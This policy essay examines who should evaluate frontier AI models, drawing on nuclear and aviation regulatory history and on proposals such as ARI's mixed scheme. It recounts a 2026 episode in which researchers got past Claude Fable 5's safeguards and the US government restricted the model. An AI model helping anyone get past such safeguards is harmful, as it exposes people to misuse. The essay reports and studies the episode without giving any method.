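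The fund is small even for this field. It is worth around $15 million, about a fifth of the commitments METR alone reported over six months of 2026. More grants will not quickly produce people who can investigate a frontier developer, so the work on skills may be more useful than the fund. Britain's assurance companies also mostly serve businesses that want to know whether an AI product is fair, secure or accurate, and few could examine a model that might be deceiving its developer.

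Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would give grants to assessors and get hiring powers like those used to staff the CHIPS programme. The grants would widen the choice of evaluators, but organisations that depended on them might hesitate to criticise CAISI's methods. Grants from several agencies, awarded for a few years at a time, would reduce that risk.

The British plan increases the supply of assurance but does not require anyone to buy it. If the government required a security audit from AI companies that wanted its contracts or a place in a Growth Zone, evaluators would have steady work and a reason to train staff. The government could announce the requirement two or three years ahead to give evaluators time to hire.

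## Whether the state can promote and police the same industry

A government that has given AI developers land, electricity and contracts has a stake in their success. If an evaluator then finds a developer's newest model unsafe, acting on the finding could stall a data centre, anger voters who expected jobs there and help a foreign rival. The officials who must act may also have approved the support, in which case the finding reflects badly on them. They can avoid these problems by narrowing the test, postponing it or keeping the result private.

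### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to license the stations and keep them safe. The same commissioners were in charge of both jobs.

In 1964 the Commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory, which it funded, to update a 1957 estimate of the worst accident a reactor could have. The 1957 figure was up to 3,400 deaths. Reactors had since grown, and the new figure was about 45,000. Neither figure accounted for how unlikely such an accident might be, so the update did not show that reactors were dangerous in practice. But the Commission kept the update from the public until 1973, when it faced a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act.

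The conflict also affected which safety questions the Commission studied. The division that developed new reactors controlled the safety research budget and gave priority to the breeder reactor, a future design. Around 1970, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core in the reactors companies were already building. The Commission issued interim rules and opened hearings in 1972. Engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules, and they complained about how headquarters ran safety research.

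Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and partly because the oil crisis had created demand for a single agency to run energy research. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency took over research and promotion.

Separating regulation from promotion did not remove the old attitudes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Later critics complained that the regulator was too cautious. An agency responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so it has little reason to approve anything quickly. In 2024 Congress told the regulator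 to rewrite its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In 2025 President Trump ordered it to set deadlines of 18 months for new licences, and removed one of its commissioners. A separate safety agency for AI would probably face the same pressure.

### The FAA and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once had a similar double role. Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the agency's main duties in 1996, after a crash in Florida. But the FAA also let manufacturers do much of its certification work. Boeing employees check designs on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays and manages them. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to them, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

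The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing wanted to avoid costly new pilot training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. During development Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

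The House transportation committee's majority staff published the fullest inquiry in 2020. They blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure.

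A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that the FAA should keep it. That committee mainly reviewed how the system was meant to work, while the House investigators read Boeing's internal messages, so the House findings are better evidence of what happened with the MAX.

The FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing all certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who do the work, and banned interference with them. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so cost gives governments much less reason to delegate. They may still delegate because they lack expertise, which was also part of the FAA's problem. Unlike the manufacturers' employees, METR's staff at Anthropic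 work for METR, so Anthropic cannot promote or dismiss them.

### Which body should do the checking

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Eight are American and one is the EU's system for large online platforms. The paper rates each on how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is, and calls the combination "criticality". It also records who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

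Government bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did most of it where companies and products were numerous and the risks were familiar, as with radio devices. Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps for governments. A government should first ask how critical an audit is, then ask who has or could build the staff, skills and access to do it, and finally choose the auditor that fits.

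For AI, they recommend that government bodies take part directly in tests that look inside a model or could reveal how to build a weapon. Private firms under government supervision could review company practices, run most security audits and test models from the outside.

Stein and colleagues describe what governments do, but they did not measure whether any of the systems prevented accidents, and nine cases are too few to separate the causes. They class aviation as a field with heavy government involvement at every step, yet Boeing's own employees did most of the certification work on the MAX. An AI law could likewise name a government evaluator while the developer did most of the testing.

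They also estimated how many staff a government would need, by scaling other agencies' audit staff to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024:

| What the agency oversees | Audit staff | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
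| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

One rough estimate is that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditors if AI remains risky and concentrated. Examining a single threat might take up to a dozen people, which is also a rough figure. The total depends heavily on how one measures the industry. The nuclear comparison, for example, scales 40 actual people up to at least 1,250. Revenue is also a poor guide to the work, because a developer whose sales double does not need twice as many audits. The estimate per threat is more useful. Five developers with five threats each would need up to 300 people if all the examinations ran at once.

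### Three designs

The first design is a government evaluator. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, suggests that CAISI could decide whether each frontier model is safe to release. CAISI could see classified information more easily than a private firm and would not depend on developers' fees. But agencies can be slow, and the White House could interfere with CAISI's decisions.

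In the second design, the government licenses private evaluators, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. Sexton thinks this could be faster and less political. But developers would pay the evaluators, and a political appointee, the Secretary of Commerce, would still decide whether to suspend a model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a mixture that starts with government. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a regulator sets minimum standards for developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. There are two questions to examine: whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Only government may answer the second. Work on the first could pass to private evaluators in three phases, separately for each kind of risk:

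1. Government examines every developer.
2. Government and an accredited IVO chosen by the developer both examine it.
3. Two IVOs examine it, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by government.

A phase begins only when a senior official certifies that enough capable evaluators exist, and the government always conducts some of the examinations itself. Developers' fees go through a fund that the regulator runs. ARI would also cap the share of an IVO's income that can come from one developer.

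The assigned evaluator matters most. In the earlier example with one fairly good evaluator, being safe raised a developer's expected subsidy by 225. Suppose a developer must satisfy two evaluators, one assigned by government and one it chooses, and it chooses one that passes everybody. The gain is still 225, because the assigned evaluator still decides the outcome. (ARI would send a marked disagreement between the two to review instead of failing the developer automatically.) Choosing a lenient evaluator therefore gains the developer nothing, provided that government assigns a competent and honest one. ARI does not require random assignment, so officials could pick a soft evaluator for a favoured company or a harsh one for an enemy.

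| | Government evaluator | Licensed private evaluators (FRONTIER Act) | ARI's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the evaluator | Government | Developer | Government, then both |
| Judges whether safeguards are adequate | Government | IVO, for the largest developers | Government |
| Can stop a model | Government, if Congress allows it | Secretary of Commerce | Senior officials, for 72 hours unless they go to court |
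| Main weakness | One agency for the White House to pressure | Developer pays; a political appointee decides | Needs expert government staff from the start |

ARI's design deals best with the problems at Boeing and in Gujarat, but its first phase requires examiners the government mostly lacks.

### CAISI and UK AISI

Ministers and officials set up the British and American AI safety institutes in 2023 without legislation, so later governments could change them without a vote. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved its focus towards crime and national security. That June, the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's published duties include both testing models for national security risks and guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, which makes it partly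 an advocate for the companies it tests.

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and, since May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Sexton, its budget is $15 million. At $300,000 per person, that would pay for 50 people, far fewer than the hundreds Stein and colleagues had in mind, and leave nothing for computing. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, a figure the conservative America First Policy Institute has also proposed.

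UK AISI has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has evaluated over 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a think tank, and was the only body outside the United States to get access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos when Anthropic first withheld it from the public. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed. But it cannot order a developer to do anything. (The CEPA author holds a fellowship funded by Google, whose models the institute tests.)

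UK AISI and CAISI both belong to government departments that promote AI. Britain's technology department runs the AI Growth Zones as well as UK AISI. The US Commerce Department houses CAISI, runs a programme to export American AI and issues export licences. In June 2026 the department used its export powers against an American developer.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls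 this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also builds its own models, found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary. The White House then asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem, and the agency confirmed that users could get around the safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

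David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A senior official told Politico, in remarks quoted by IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further worry that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

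Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the bypass had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and some of its own older models, and reported that all of them could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

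The National Security Agency confirmed that a bypass existed, and Anthropic did not deny it. They disagreed about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, and nobody had a standard for measuring that. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes one, which would score a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic's tests support its claim about the reported case but do not show what else a determined attacker might have got from Fable by the same method.

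The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and computing power for testing. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is a much looser test than whether an attacker could misuse the model.

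Sexton complains that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such order, and asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic. There was some reason to ask, because in February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* reports that a federal judge criticised that decision in March, writing that the law did not support branding a company a potential saboteur "for expressing disagreement with the government". It also quotes a legal scholar, Alan Rozenshtein, who thought the export order had a stronger legal basis.

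By 1 July the government had asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), which weakens the complaint Sexton made in August. Still, delaying a launch is much milder than withdrawing a product already in use. Officials seem to have had a real security concern, and there is no public proof that they wanted to punish Anthropic. But they published no comparison with rival models, so they could not show that they would have treated another company the same way.

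### Whether a private evaluator would help

Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that private evaluators should do the work inside AI companies because government officials there would be too intrusive. Private evaluators could also serve whichever department ended up in charge of AI, while a team inside one department might lose its role in a political fight. Leicht accepts that government would need enough expertise to oversee these evaluators, who may grow too close to developers.

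Leicht's short-term plan relies on the White House calling a developer and asking it to admit an evaluator. Companies would agree because they fear what might happen if they refused. Leicht calls this objectionable but thinks Congress will not act in time. The plan could get evaluators admitted quickly, but an administration could use the same pressure to demand favours from developers.

Private evaluators were already involved in the Fable case. Anthropic says that outside organisations and the American and British governments helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and that none found a method that unlocked a wide range of attacks. The order came anyway, after another company called officials who, according to Sexton, had not taken part in the earlier tests. A private evaluator protects a developer from political misuse only if the law requires officials to consider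 its findings.

Licensing could also shift the pressure onto the evaluator. A government that wants a national champion's model released, or a critic's model stopped, could threaten the evaluator's licence, contracts or access to classified information. Several evaluators would be harder to pressure than one, but only if officials could not choose among them after learning their views.

Court review would help more. Under ARI's scheme, the 12 June order would have lapsed after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it and shown substantial evidence of severe harm. The controls actually lasted 18 days without a public hearing. Congress could also require officials who restrict one model to run the same test on its closest rivals and publish as much of the comparison as security allows. CAISI could probably have done that within days, since Anthropic did much of it in under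 three weeks.

### Fusion with the state, and review without power

Clyde Wayne Crews Jr. of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, objects to the whole approach. In CEI's *Welcome to the Machine*, he argues that subsidies, standards boards and partnerships entangle business with government, so that a few large companies get the support and help write the rules while smaller ones struggle with the paperwork. He also warns that a later administration could use the same arrangements to impose its politics. Crews would ban federal subsidies for favoured technologies, cut the government's own use of AI and leave more of the risk to insurers and contracts.

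Crews's argument was aimed at OpenAI's industrial policy paper, not independent evaluators, but it applies strongly to conditional support. A company that depends on the state for land, power and export licences will find it hard to refuse an improper request, whatever the written conditions. The dispute over Fable makes that danger easy to imagine. Ending the subsidies would also remove one reason for officials to ignore an unfavourable finding.

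It would not remove all of them, because governments would still want AI for defence and growth. It also would not make developers pay for harm beyond what they or their insurers could cover. The stronger lesson from Crews is that the conditions should be narrow and written down, so that a company can lose a grid connection for failing a security audit but not for criticising the president.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that government review is too weak. Hatheway argues that examining a model is not meaningful oversight if the result has no consequences, especially when the companies help design the review. The article was written in May, when the White House was considering a review that might not be able to block a release.

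Voluntary review can still do some good, as the repairs to GPT-5 show, but it depends on the developer's willingness to make them. The events of June also complicate the complaint, because they showed that the government had plenty of power. CAISI had no authority to stop a model it examined, but the Commerce Secretary could stop one without publishing an examination. Hatheway proposes a network of university and nonprofit institutes with their own computers and stable funding, some of it taken from existing technology subsidies. This would improve the evidence and make it harder for government or industry to suppress, but Congress would still have to specify who must act on it.
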